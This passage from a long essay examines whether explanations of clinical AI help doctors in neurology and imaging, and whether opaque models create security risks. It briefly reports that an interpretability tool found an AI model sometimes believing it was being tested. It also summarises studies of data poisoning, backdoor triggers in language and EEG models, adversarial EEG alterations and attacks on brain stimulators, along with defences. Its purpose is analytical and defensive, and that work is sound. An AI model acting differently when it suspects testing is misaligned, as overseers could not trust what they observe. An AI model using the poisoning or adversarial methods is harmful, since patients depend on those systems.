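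Teams at two leading laboratories have turned away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

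Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these translators. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. One part receives the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some point and writes a description in words.
2. The other part sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
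3. Training rewards both parts when the reproduction is close.

A description that leaves out important information should make the numbers hard to reproduce, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, using phrases that help to reproduce the numbers but mean something different to a human reader. The team therefore checked its main findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the translator revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested, which a person reading only its output would have missed.

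Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that single neurons, the basic units of a network, are much easier to understand than most of the field had thought. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that about 90% of these responses in one language model have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this important but doubts it means researchers will soon understand whole networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Knowing what a neuron responds to is therefore useful, but it does not yet replace ordinary training and testing.

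All of this work concerns language models, whose internal features often correspond to ideas people already have words for. A network trained on EEG may rely on a combination of rhythms that no neurologist has named, and researchers could find that combination without doctors knowing what it means.

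## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

A clinician could receive an accurate explanation and still make the same decision, or a worse one. To find out whether explanations help, researchers need to compare three conditions: clinicians working without AI, clinicians who see only the AI's output, and clinicians who see the output with an explanation. The same people can work under all three conditions, or researchers can assign them to groups at random. Comparing the explanation condition with the no-AI condition shows only whether the output and explanation help together, so researchers need the AI-only condition to measure what the explanation adds. The ProtoPMed-EEG user study had no AI-only condition.

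The test also has to include cases that the AI gets wrong. An explanation that merely makes the AI more persuasive will reduce under-reliance, where clinicians reject correct advice, but increase over-reliance, where they follow wrong advice.

Suppose doctors check 100 head scans for bleeding, with a yes-or-no answer for each. The table shows how two imaginary explanations might affect them.

| Help | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct diagnoses if AI is right on 80 scans | Correct diagnoses if AI is right on 50 scans |
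|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% | 30% | 70 | 70 |
| AI with a persuasive explanation | 85% | 45% | 79 | 70 |
| AI with an informative explanation | 80% | 15% | 81 | 82.5 |

When the AI is usually right, the persuasive explanation looks almost as good as the informative one, because doctors gain by following the AI's advice more often. But they have not become better at telling good advice from bad, and the gain disappears if the AI does poorly on a new group of patients.

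A rise in trust or confidence can mislead researchers in the same way. If an explanation makes doctors surer of wrong outputs as well as right ones, they are less likely to order a second scan that would reveal the mistake. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies, found that 33 explicitly measured trust or confidence, and 24 of those reported an improvement. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two of the six found that explanations helped, and two found that they did harm.

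### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), an influential early experiment, gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. One group also saw heatmaps, which could in principle have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

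Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps therefore did not reliably protect clinicians against a bad model. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so they may not have known what to look for. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025) also raised the need for AI training.

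### Experiments with brain scans

The largest three-condition experiment on brain images concerns bleeding inside the skull. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes how 125 participants from ten countries each reviewed 50 patients' head CT scans in three separate sessions. They had no AI in one session, saw its prediction in another, and saw the prediction with annotations on the scan in the third. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields, and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

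Rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, and participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a doctor who was right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time. But the ratio compares correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the advice itself and excludes cases in which the AI was wrong.

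The finding that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance also depends on the mix of cases, because participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. Over-reliance could do more harm in a hospital whose AI made more mistakes.

Annotations may suit the task of detecting brain bleeds unusually well, since a radiologist can look where the AI has marked a bleed and check. An outline around a shrunken hippocampus would be much less useful, because shrinkage alone does not establish Alzheimer's disease.

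A smaller experiment, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, was less favourable to explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes made after seeing the explanations were wrong. A poor choice of heatmap is unlikely to explain the result, because SmoothGrad did best in Siegel and colleagues' tests. Because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence, some of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again.

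Other brain-imaging studies measure the effect of AI assistance but cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, asked 11 radiologists to predict whether a tumour would show up brightly after an injection of contrast dye, using only scans taken without it. Each radiologist reviewed 100 cases. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.698 to 0.743 with the model's help, but the model alone reached 0.824, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

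The radiologists' confidence also rose, from 6.9 to 7.2 out of 10, and in this case it became a better guide to their accuracy. Each extra point of confidence went with about 5 percentage points of extra accuracy before they had the model's help and about 10 with it, which is close to the ideal for a ten-point scale. This closer link between confidence and accuracy is a better reason for optimism than the rise in confidence itself.

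*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment by economists, found that professional radiologists did not benefit fully from AI because they gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and a model both react to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings. An accurate explanation could help by showing which evidence the model had used.

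In a British study, Novak (2026) had 30 readers review 150 head CT scans with and without software that marks abnormalities on the image. With the software, readers caught more critical abnormalities (sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%) but also raised more false alarms (specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%). Readers never saw the software's conclusions without the markings, so how much the markings contributed to either change is unknown.

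Nobody appears to have published an EEG study comparing AI alone with AI plus an explanation, so the case for showing clinicians EEG prototypes depends partly on evidence from other specialties.

### Heatmaps, similar cases and written reasons

The most detailed comparison of different explanations comes from dermatology. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 623 members of the public photographs of skin and asked whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw the AI's prediction with either a confidence figure, a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

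| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every step down the table made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The written explanation came first overall because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same with a worse model, written explanations would lose their advantage over the confidence figure once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time:

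4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.58,

where p is the AI's accuracy, 4.8 is the extra gain from written explanations when the AI is right, and 6.5 is the extra loss when it is wrong.

The team also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points with the confidence figure alone and 18 with written explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

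Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, since their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because doctors who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. They could have swapped their own wrong answers for the AI's without lowering their score. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more convincing. The students were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right.

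Heatmaps have a poor record in other specialties too. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even when they came with numerical information. In another experiment, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the AI's explanations became more detailed.

The review is more positive about similar cases and counterfactuals, which are images altered so that the output would change. These may work better because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of glancing at a coloured area. But the evidence that they improve decisions is limited. The strongest counterfactual study tested 118 non-experts, and Ud Din and colleagues report advantages over two kinds of heatmap only in understanding, trust and satisfaction. A study of similar cases had only 16 readers, whose accuracy rose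 from 78.8% to 80.9%.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested prototype explanations, the kind ProtoPMed-EEG uses, in pregnancy ultrasound. Ten sonographers estimated fetal age from scans alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with prototypes as well. The predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding prototypes reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with prototypes than without. If EEG is similar, most of the 24-point gain in the ProtoPMed-EEG study came from the predictions rather than the matching recordings, but the tasks are very different and ten sonographers are too few to settle this.

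A confidence figure is the simplest aid and could help doctors decide when to overrule a model, provided the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Many general-purpose models don't meet this condition. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The test deducted points for confident mistakes and none for "I don't know". Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the highest-scoring model 758, although the most accurate models nearly matched the radiologists on the number of correct diagnoses. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

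### Does step-by-step reasoning help radiologists?

The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from general radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, including 20 with a neuroradiology specialty, to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a CT or MRI image. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

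The data only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75% to 80%, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but the effect was no longer significant when the team looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. This smaller set left out many of the cases in which advice mattered most, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

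Radiologists accepted about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when the model gave a single diagnosis, so the reasoning apparently did not make errors easier to spot. With the list of five, they accepted a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The list seems to have made them less careful, although it resembles how doctors normally work and many people would expect it to have the opposite effect.

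An explanation in doctors' own terms may still help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system whose explanations closely matched those that clinicians gave. The explanations raised trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). Dermatologists have agreed visual signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border, that an explanation can refer to, but doctors who read local field potentials from a brain implant have no comparable set of signs.

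### Novices, experts and who decides first

Novices often gain more from AI because they start from a lower level. In *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study on identifying the causes of brain bleeds, AI raised trainees' accuracy from 0.69 to 0.74 and specialists' from 0.72 to 0.75. That study measured the effect of AI help as a whole, while an earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's group examined annotations specifically. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the annotations significantly helped internal and emergency medicine doctors, while radiologists improved only slightly.

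This pattern did not hold among the dermatologists in the 2024 melanoma study, where the benefit of explanations was unrelated to experience. Novices are also less able to notice a bad explanation. Orson Xu, the dermatology study's lead author, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, "The same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." Clinicians on a night ward without an EEG specialist therefore stand to gain the most from a good model, but they are also the least able to catch its mistakes when the explanation is persuasive.

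One possible safeguard is for doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In Xu and colleagues' study, when primary care doctors saw written explanations first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order. Committing to a diagnosis first might also make doctors more reluctant to change their minds. *Calibrating Reliance* had more than 300 medical professionals decide before seeing the AI's advice, on tasks such as reading knee MRIs and spinal X-rays. The advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and failing to use good advice was more common than following bad advice. The study did not compare the two orders, so it cannot show that deciding first caused these results.

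### Time, and what happens to patients

Explanations take time to read. In the brain-bleed experiment, correct annotated advice shortened reading by only 1.8 seconds compared with no AI, which could be due to chance. Radiologists in Ruffle and colleagues' tumour study sped up from 46 to 31 seconds per case, but that study did not test an explanation. Faster reading is good only if radiologists still check the model's answer.

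Clinicians can behave differently in a working hospital than in an experiment. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while interpreting real chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. Another study in routine care, at three centres, found a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the result may depend on the specialty and on how well the tool fits clinicians' work.

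A better or faster diagnosis may not change treatment. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of software that detects bleeding on head CT scans. The software could have saved more than 30 minutes for 17 of 139 patients, but all 17 had routine scans, and none needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care. The study was not about explanations, but an explanation that saved a doctor a few minutes may also leave treatment unchanged.

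Ud Din and colleagues found that none of the 51 imaging studies, eight of them on the brain, measured later patient outcomes. None followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a model or stopped reading its explanations. The Chinese stroke trial did measure outcomes, but only for a decision-support system as a whole. To isolate the effect of explanations, a similar trial could switch them off in half of the hospitals. It would need to be very large, because explanations probably account for only a fraction of the system's benefit.

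## Does opaque clinical AI create a security risk?

In the chest X-ray experiment with 457 clinicians, researchers deliberately biased a model, and heatmaps did not reliably help clinicians notice. An attacker could do something similar to a model that a hospital depends on. Some critics of black boxes argue that this possibility makes opacity a security risk. They reason that when an attacker corrupts or deceives a clinical model, the damage can look like ordinary error, and people who cannot see the model's reasons will take longer to find it.

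An attacker can interfere with a model in two main ways. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns an error the attacker wants, which can affect every later patient. An adversarial example is an input, such as a scan or recording, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model misreads it. It affects only that input.

### How little bad data it takes

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and report that attacks with 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically succeed at least 60% of the time. Many of these attacks plant a trigger, or backdoor, a feature meant to make the model give the attacker's chosen output. The success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce this output.

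In the paper's main example, an insider has poisoned 250 of the million images used to train a radiology model, or 0.025%. A network usually goes through its training data several times, so in three to five passes it processes poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times. The other 999,750 images do little to correct the error, because few or none of them contain the trigger.

The 60% figure probably overstates how often an attack on a hospital would work. Abtahi and colleagues prioritized studies that reported reproducible attacks, so failed attempts are probably missing. The experiments were also done in laboratories, and many of those on image networks used general benchmark pictures instead of medical scans.

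The claim that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share rests largely on research with language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger phrase that made models produce gibberish. It took 250 poisoned documents to do this in both the smallest model and the largest, which learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Attacks with 100 documents failed. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

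Other kinds of model may be harder to poison. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) tested two DNA models, which are relevant here because Pleiades, the model behind Goodfire's Alzheimer's finding, also reads DNA. Neither showed any planted behaviour until poisoned sequences made up about 0.35% of the training data, 14 times the share in the radiology example. The researchers raised this share gradually during training, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the number of poisoned sequences. The results are still a reason not to apply the 0.025% figure to every kind of model.

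*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on brain-computer interfaces and related devices. In one experiment, researchers planted triggers in three kinds of interface by poisoning a small fraction of EEG samples, without lowering accuracy on clean recordings. In another, they poisoned public EEG data, and the trigger took effect only after a user had adapted a model trained on that data to their own recordings. Bagley and colleagues acknowledge that the language-model result may not carry over to large models of brain data, but they advise developers to assume that it does until someone shows otherwise. This is a sensible precaution for a security team, but it does not show how many EEG samples an attacker would need to poison.

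### Deceiving a finished model

Some people who cannot speak or move use devices that let them spell words with their brain activity. Bagley and colleagues describe an experiment in which tiny changes to the EEG signal made such devices output any character the researchers chose, whatever the user intended.

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) examines a risk that arises when many developers build on one public model. A company can download a large EEG model, adapt it to its own task and keep the result private. Cong and colleagues used the public model and a small set of labelled examples to prepare altered recordings, then tested these on private models they had never queried. Across 36 combinations of public model, task and training method, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The average drop was 31.8 points for models in which only a new final step had been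 trained and 14.0 points for fully retrained models.

Seizure detection was one of the three tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over three public models, where 50% is guessing.

| Seizure detector | Original recordings | With random noise | With deliberate alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly adapted, new patients | 58% | 59% | 24% |
| Fully retrained, new patients | 62% | 62% | 55% |
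| Lightly adapted, same patients as in training | 70% | 68% | 48% |
| Fully retrained, same patients as in training | 77% | 77% | 67% |

Random noise made little difference, so the detectors failed because of how the researchers had designed the alterations. However, even before the alterations, the detectors did only slightly better than guessing on new patients, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy one that weak. The results therefore don't show how a good commercial product would perform.

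An attacker would also have to change the digital recording before it reached the model. Someone with that much access to a hospital's network could harm patients in simpler ways, such as deleting the recording or swapping two patients' files. Adversarial examples would mainly appeal to an attacker who wanted the error to go unnoticed.

Some attacks do not require access to the network. Bagley and colleagues describe researchers who used radio signals to feed false readings into EEG equipment from about three metres away, even through walls. The attack worked on a spelling device, a drone controller and a meditation aid that responds to brain activity. The concentration headset might be vulnerable to the same interference.

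### Damage that looks like ordinary error

A poisoned model can do well on ordinary tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of seizures until an attacker makes it miss every seizure in recordings that contain a trigger. If the trigger is present in 20 of 1,000 seizures, the detector still catches 90% of the other 980, or 882. Its overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 88.2%, a change too small for most hospitals to notice. If the hospital's test recordings never contain the trigger, the measured sensitivity does not fall.

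Testing by subgroup would expose the attack if the trigger were something testers would think to check, such as the patient's age, but they might still misread the result. In the radiology example from Abtahi and colleagues, the poisoned model misses cancers mostly in certain demographic groups, and the errors resemble known inequalities in care. A hospital that noticed them would probably look for unrepresentative data before suspecting sabotage.

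Attacks are also harder to detect because brain recordings change so much on their own. EEG varies with the time of day, medication, the course of a disease and how well the electrodes touch the skin, so engineers have to recalibrate many devices regularly. Bagley and colleagues warn that an attacker could shift a device's input gradually, and that existing methods for detecting drift cannot distinguish this from natural change.

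Ordinary interference can be as damaging as an attack. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) tested a recent seizure detector on hospital EEG recordings with added random noise. As the added noise increased from almost none to as strong as the signal, the share of seizures detected fell from 57% to 36%, and false alarms fell from 16.7 to 1.5 a day. Nurses might welcome the drop in alarms without realising that the detector was missing more seizures. A deliberate attack that made the detector less sensitive could look the same on the ward.

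A hospital could therefore plausibly mistake an attack for ordinary error, but it is much less certain how long the mistake would last. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, but they base this on expert judgement rather than the history of real attacks. Their eight attack scenarios, which range from a poisoned pneumonia detector to a corrupted system for allocating donor organs, are also hypothetical. They rate their confidence in five scenarios as medium and in three as low.

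### When the output is an electric current

A corrupted diagnostic model usually harms a patient through a doctor's decision, so the doctor has some chance to catch the error, but a stimulator acts on the brain directly. According to Bagley and colleagues, an attacker could block a deep brain stimulator so that the patient's tremor returned, then demand a ransom to restore the treatment. A device that can make many brain cells fire together could in principle cause a seizure, and a long seizure can be fatal. The risk would be greater for patients taking drugs that make seizures more likely. They could be harmed even without an attacker if nobody adjusted the device after a new prescription.

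Data poisoning poses little threat to today's adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease, because their rules do not come from training data. An attacker would have to interfere with the recorded signal, the settings or the software. If a false signal made the beta rhythm appear strong, a single-threshold device would increase the current, as designed. That rule is easy to understand, but this would not protect the patient, and it would help an attacker predict what the device will do. Poisoning would become a more serious concern if manufacturers replaced these rules with learned controllers.

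Nobody appears to have documented a real attack of this kind on a patient. The attacks on brain devices that Bagley and colleagues discuss are laboratory demonstrations or predictions. The World Economic Forum's *The neurosecurity stack* states that more than 70% of commercial neurotechnology devices have exploitable vulnerabilities, but it gives no source, and the figure doesn't show that any device has been attacked. The lack of known cases is more reassuring for stimulators than for diagnostic models, because a patient would probably notice if an attack on a stimulator made their tremor return.

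Some people may also have a motive to attack diagnostic models. *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that a patient might want a false result to move up a surgical waiting list, a clinician might want to bill for unnecessary treatment, and an insurer could have a financial stake in a model's output. These attackers would have good reason to make the damage look like an ordinary mistake.

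### Whether a readable model is safer

Inspection should work best on a model small enough to read in full. The seizure score 2HELPS2B has only six items, too few to hide a trigger. A dementia model that adds up curves for age, memory score and hippocampal volume is nearly as easy to inspect, and an auditor can examine all of it before any patient is at risk. A post-hoc explanation usually covers one output at a time, so it can reveal a trigger only if the auditor examines an input that contains it.

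Chang and colleagues describe a study in which Nwadike and colleagues planted a trigger in a model that reads chest X-rays, then showed that explanations could help identify the attack while the model was in use. But heatmaps can also highlight a mark that a network never learned to rely on, like the watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment. An auditor who treated every highlighted mark as sabotage could wrongly conclude that a clean model had been tampered with.

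Abtahi and colleagues recommend models whose design limits what they can output. Their example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements. If poisoning put a point in an anatomically impossible place, a simple check would catch it. Software that measures the hippocampus could have similar limits, but they would mostly miss poisoning that made every hippocampus look 10% smaller. Most of the measurements would stay within the normal range, and they could still push patients towards a diagnosis of dementia.

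Attackers can also poison the data behind a simple model. Suppose false records made it appear that a history of seizures did not predict new ones. The algorithm that builds the points score would give seizure history fewer points or drop it, and a neurologist would probably object, knowing that past seizures do predict new ones. A false curve for a less familiar measurement could easily pass inspection. Real data also contain strange patterns with innocent causes, such as the apparent benefit of asthma, so a reader who noticed one would not necessarily suspect an attack.

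Partly interpretable models are harder to check. ProtoPMed-EEG reuses the feature extractor from a black-box model, so a backdoor planted in that model could survive in ProtoPMed-EEG. The similarity scores shown to clinicians would not reveal it.

Readability offers even less protection against altered inputs. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested three models that use EEG to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. One was a neural network, EEGNet. The other two, CSP+LDA and FBCSP+LDA, are older methods that combine the EEG channels using fixed weights and then make a decision from a weighted sum. The table gives averages for nine people, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

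| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Drop with small alterations | Drop with moderate alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59.4% | 5.7 points | 25.7 points |
| CSP+LDA | 58.6% | 6.5 points | 33.5 points |
| FBCSP+LDA | 61.7% | 5.3 points | 24.4 points |

The simpler models were about as easy to fool as EEGNet. EEGNet has only 2,484 parameters, so the comparison does not show how simple models compare with very large ones. But it is good evidence that attackers can fool a model even when a person can read all of its weights. Strong random noise also lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 30.9 points, so a developer who prepared only for deliberate attacks would overlook noise, which is a more common problem.

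A smaller network is not necessarily safer either. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports that its lightweight network withstood attacks better than three others, but some of its figures are hard to believe. One of the other networks was right 47.7% of the time on clean recordings and 99.4% under one of the attacks. An attack should not double a model's accuracy, so the tests probably differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

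The claim that opacity delays the detection of poisoning is reasonable but unproven, because nobody appears to have compared how quickly auditors find the same poisoning in readable and opaque models. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that patient safety may require interpretable systems for life-or-death decisions, but the studies they draw on mainly show that attackers can poison models. To test whether readability helps, researchers could give auditors clean and poisoned models of both kinds and measure how many they classify correctly and how long they take.

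### What explanations and disclosure give an attacker

Chang and colleagues warn that attackers who can see a model's explanations may use them to strengthen other attacks. They may also tamper with the explanations themselves, so that a heatmap still highlights the hippocampus, as a doctor would expect, while the model responds to something else. Post-hoc explanations are especially vulnerable to this because a method separate from the model produces them. With a points score, an attacker would have to falsify the displayed total, which a doctor could catch by adding up the points.

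Access to a model's internal workings can also compromise patients' privacy. Bindra trained a model to recognise emotions from the EEGs of 15 people. Using the numbers inside the model, a simple classifier correctly identified the person 48% of the time in a later recording session, compared with 7% for guessing. A company that shared such numbers to help outsiders understand its model could reveal whose brain activity they came from.

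Full secrecy is a poor solution. Cong and colleagues successfully attacked private models because those models were derived from a public one, and secrecy would also have kept out independent auditors who might have found the weakness. A manufacturer can instead give auditors confidential access to the full model while publishing its purpose, data sources and test results. An attacker would probably learn little from those facts about how to deceive the model, but a hospital would learn whether it was derived from the same public model as the hospital's other systems.

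### Defences that need no explanation

The World Economic Forum lists explainability as one of many security measures, along with adversarial testing, digital signatures and supplier checks. Several of the other measures work just as well on opaque AI.

| Defence | What it can stop or reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where data came from | Data that someone altered or added without permission | False data from an authorised insider |
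| Comparison of several models | An error that only one model makes | An error that all the models share |
| Signed software | Software that someone has replaced or changed | A poisoned model that the maker signed unknowingly |
| Fixed stimulation limits | Commands outside the safe range, whatever their cause | Harmful commands within the range |
| Inspection of a readable model | Rules that make no medical sense | False rules that look plausible, and altered inputs |

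Data provenance means keeping a record of where each training sample came from, usually with a cryptographic check that shows whether anyone has changed it since. This would not stop the insiders who most concern Abtahi and colleagues, such as radiology technicians and data analysts, because adding data is part of their job. But it could help a hospital find poisoned samples. In one of their examples, 50 hospitals pool a million samples, and one hospital's 20,000 samples include 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned samples are 0.025% of the pool but 1.25% of that hospital's data. An auditor who can sort the data by source is much more likely to spot them, and can retrain the model without that hospital's data to see whether the errors disappear.

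Another defence is to run several different models on each patient and look for unusual disagreement. Abtahi and colleagues propose such a system, MEDLEY, which would alert staff if, for instance, the models suddenly began to disagree about one group of patients. Nobody has validated it as a defence against poisoning, and its developers have not measured its cost or how many false alerts it would raise. They note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed as often, a hospital with 10,000 scans a year would have 300 to 500 disagreements without any attack. Attacks would be even harder to detect in EEG, given how often specialists disagreed in Jing and colleagues' study.

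The comparison is useful only if the models fail in different ways. If three companies built their seizure detectors from the same public EEG model, a single altered recording could mislead all three. Mohammadi and Zarei found a related problem within one detector. They ran it five times on each recording with random parts of it switched off, because an uncertain prediction will often change between runs. For the stretches of seizure that the detector had missed, the runs mostly agreed on the wrong answer, and on average fewer than 5% of them recognised the seizure.

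Digital signatures let a device check that its software came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it. The technology is well established, but Bagley and colleagues report that commercial brain-computer headsets often lack such checks. Even with these checks, a device will accept a model that the manufacturer trained on poisoned data and then signed, because the model did come from the manufacturer.

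Some developers also calculate a mathematical guarantee of robustness, such as

change in output ≤ L × ε,

where ε is the size of the change to the input and L is a limit worked out from the model's weights. In Bindra's tests, this guarantee held for all nine people even as the network's accuracy fell by 25.7 points. Suppose a model gives "left hand" a score of 3 and "right hand" a score of 2, and the guarantee is that neither score will move by more than 40. The guarantee is true, but much smaller movements would reverse the answer. To be useful, the limit has to be small compared with the gap between the two highest scores, and Bindra found no recordings for which it was small enough. A hospital should therefore ask what a guarantee covers and not accept it as proof of safety.

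Fixed limits on a brain stimulator protect the patient whether a dangerous command comes from an attacker, a poisoned model or a mistake. Engineers can cap the current and how quickly it changes, using a part of the device that the AI cannot alter. A maximum alone would not stop an attacker from switching the treatment off, so the device would also need a minimum, or a rule that returns it to constant stimulation when commands look abnormal. The patient and clinicians would still need a secure way to turn it off in an emergency. Security systems that filter commands to brain devices are still research prototypes, according to Bagley and colleagues, so patients cannot yet count on having them.

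For a stimulator, these limits and signed software are more urgent than a readable model. An intensive care unit would gain more from having experts regularly reread a sample of its EEGs, which can reveal missed seizures whatever caused the misses. Inspecting the model is most valuable in a memory clinic, where errors are slow to surface and data from a malicious insider could pass every provenance check. The clinic therefore has a modest security reason to prefer a readable model, as long as someone inspects it.

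## Should cognitive enhancement be held to a different standard?

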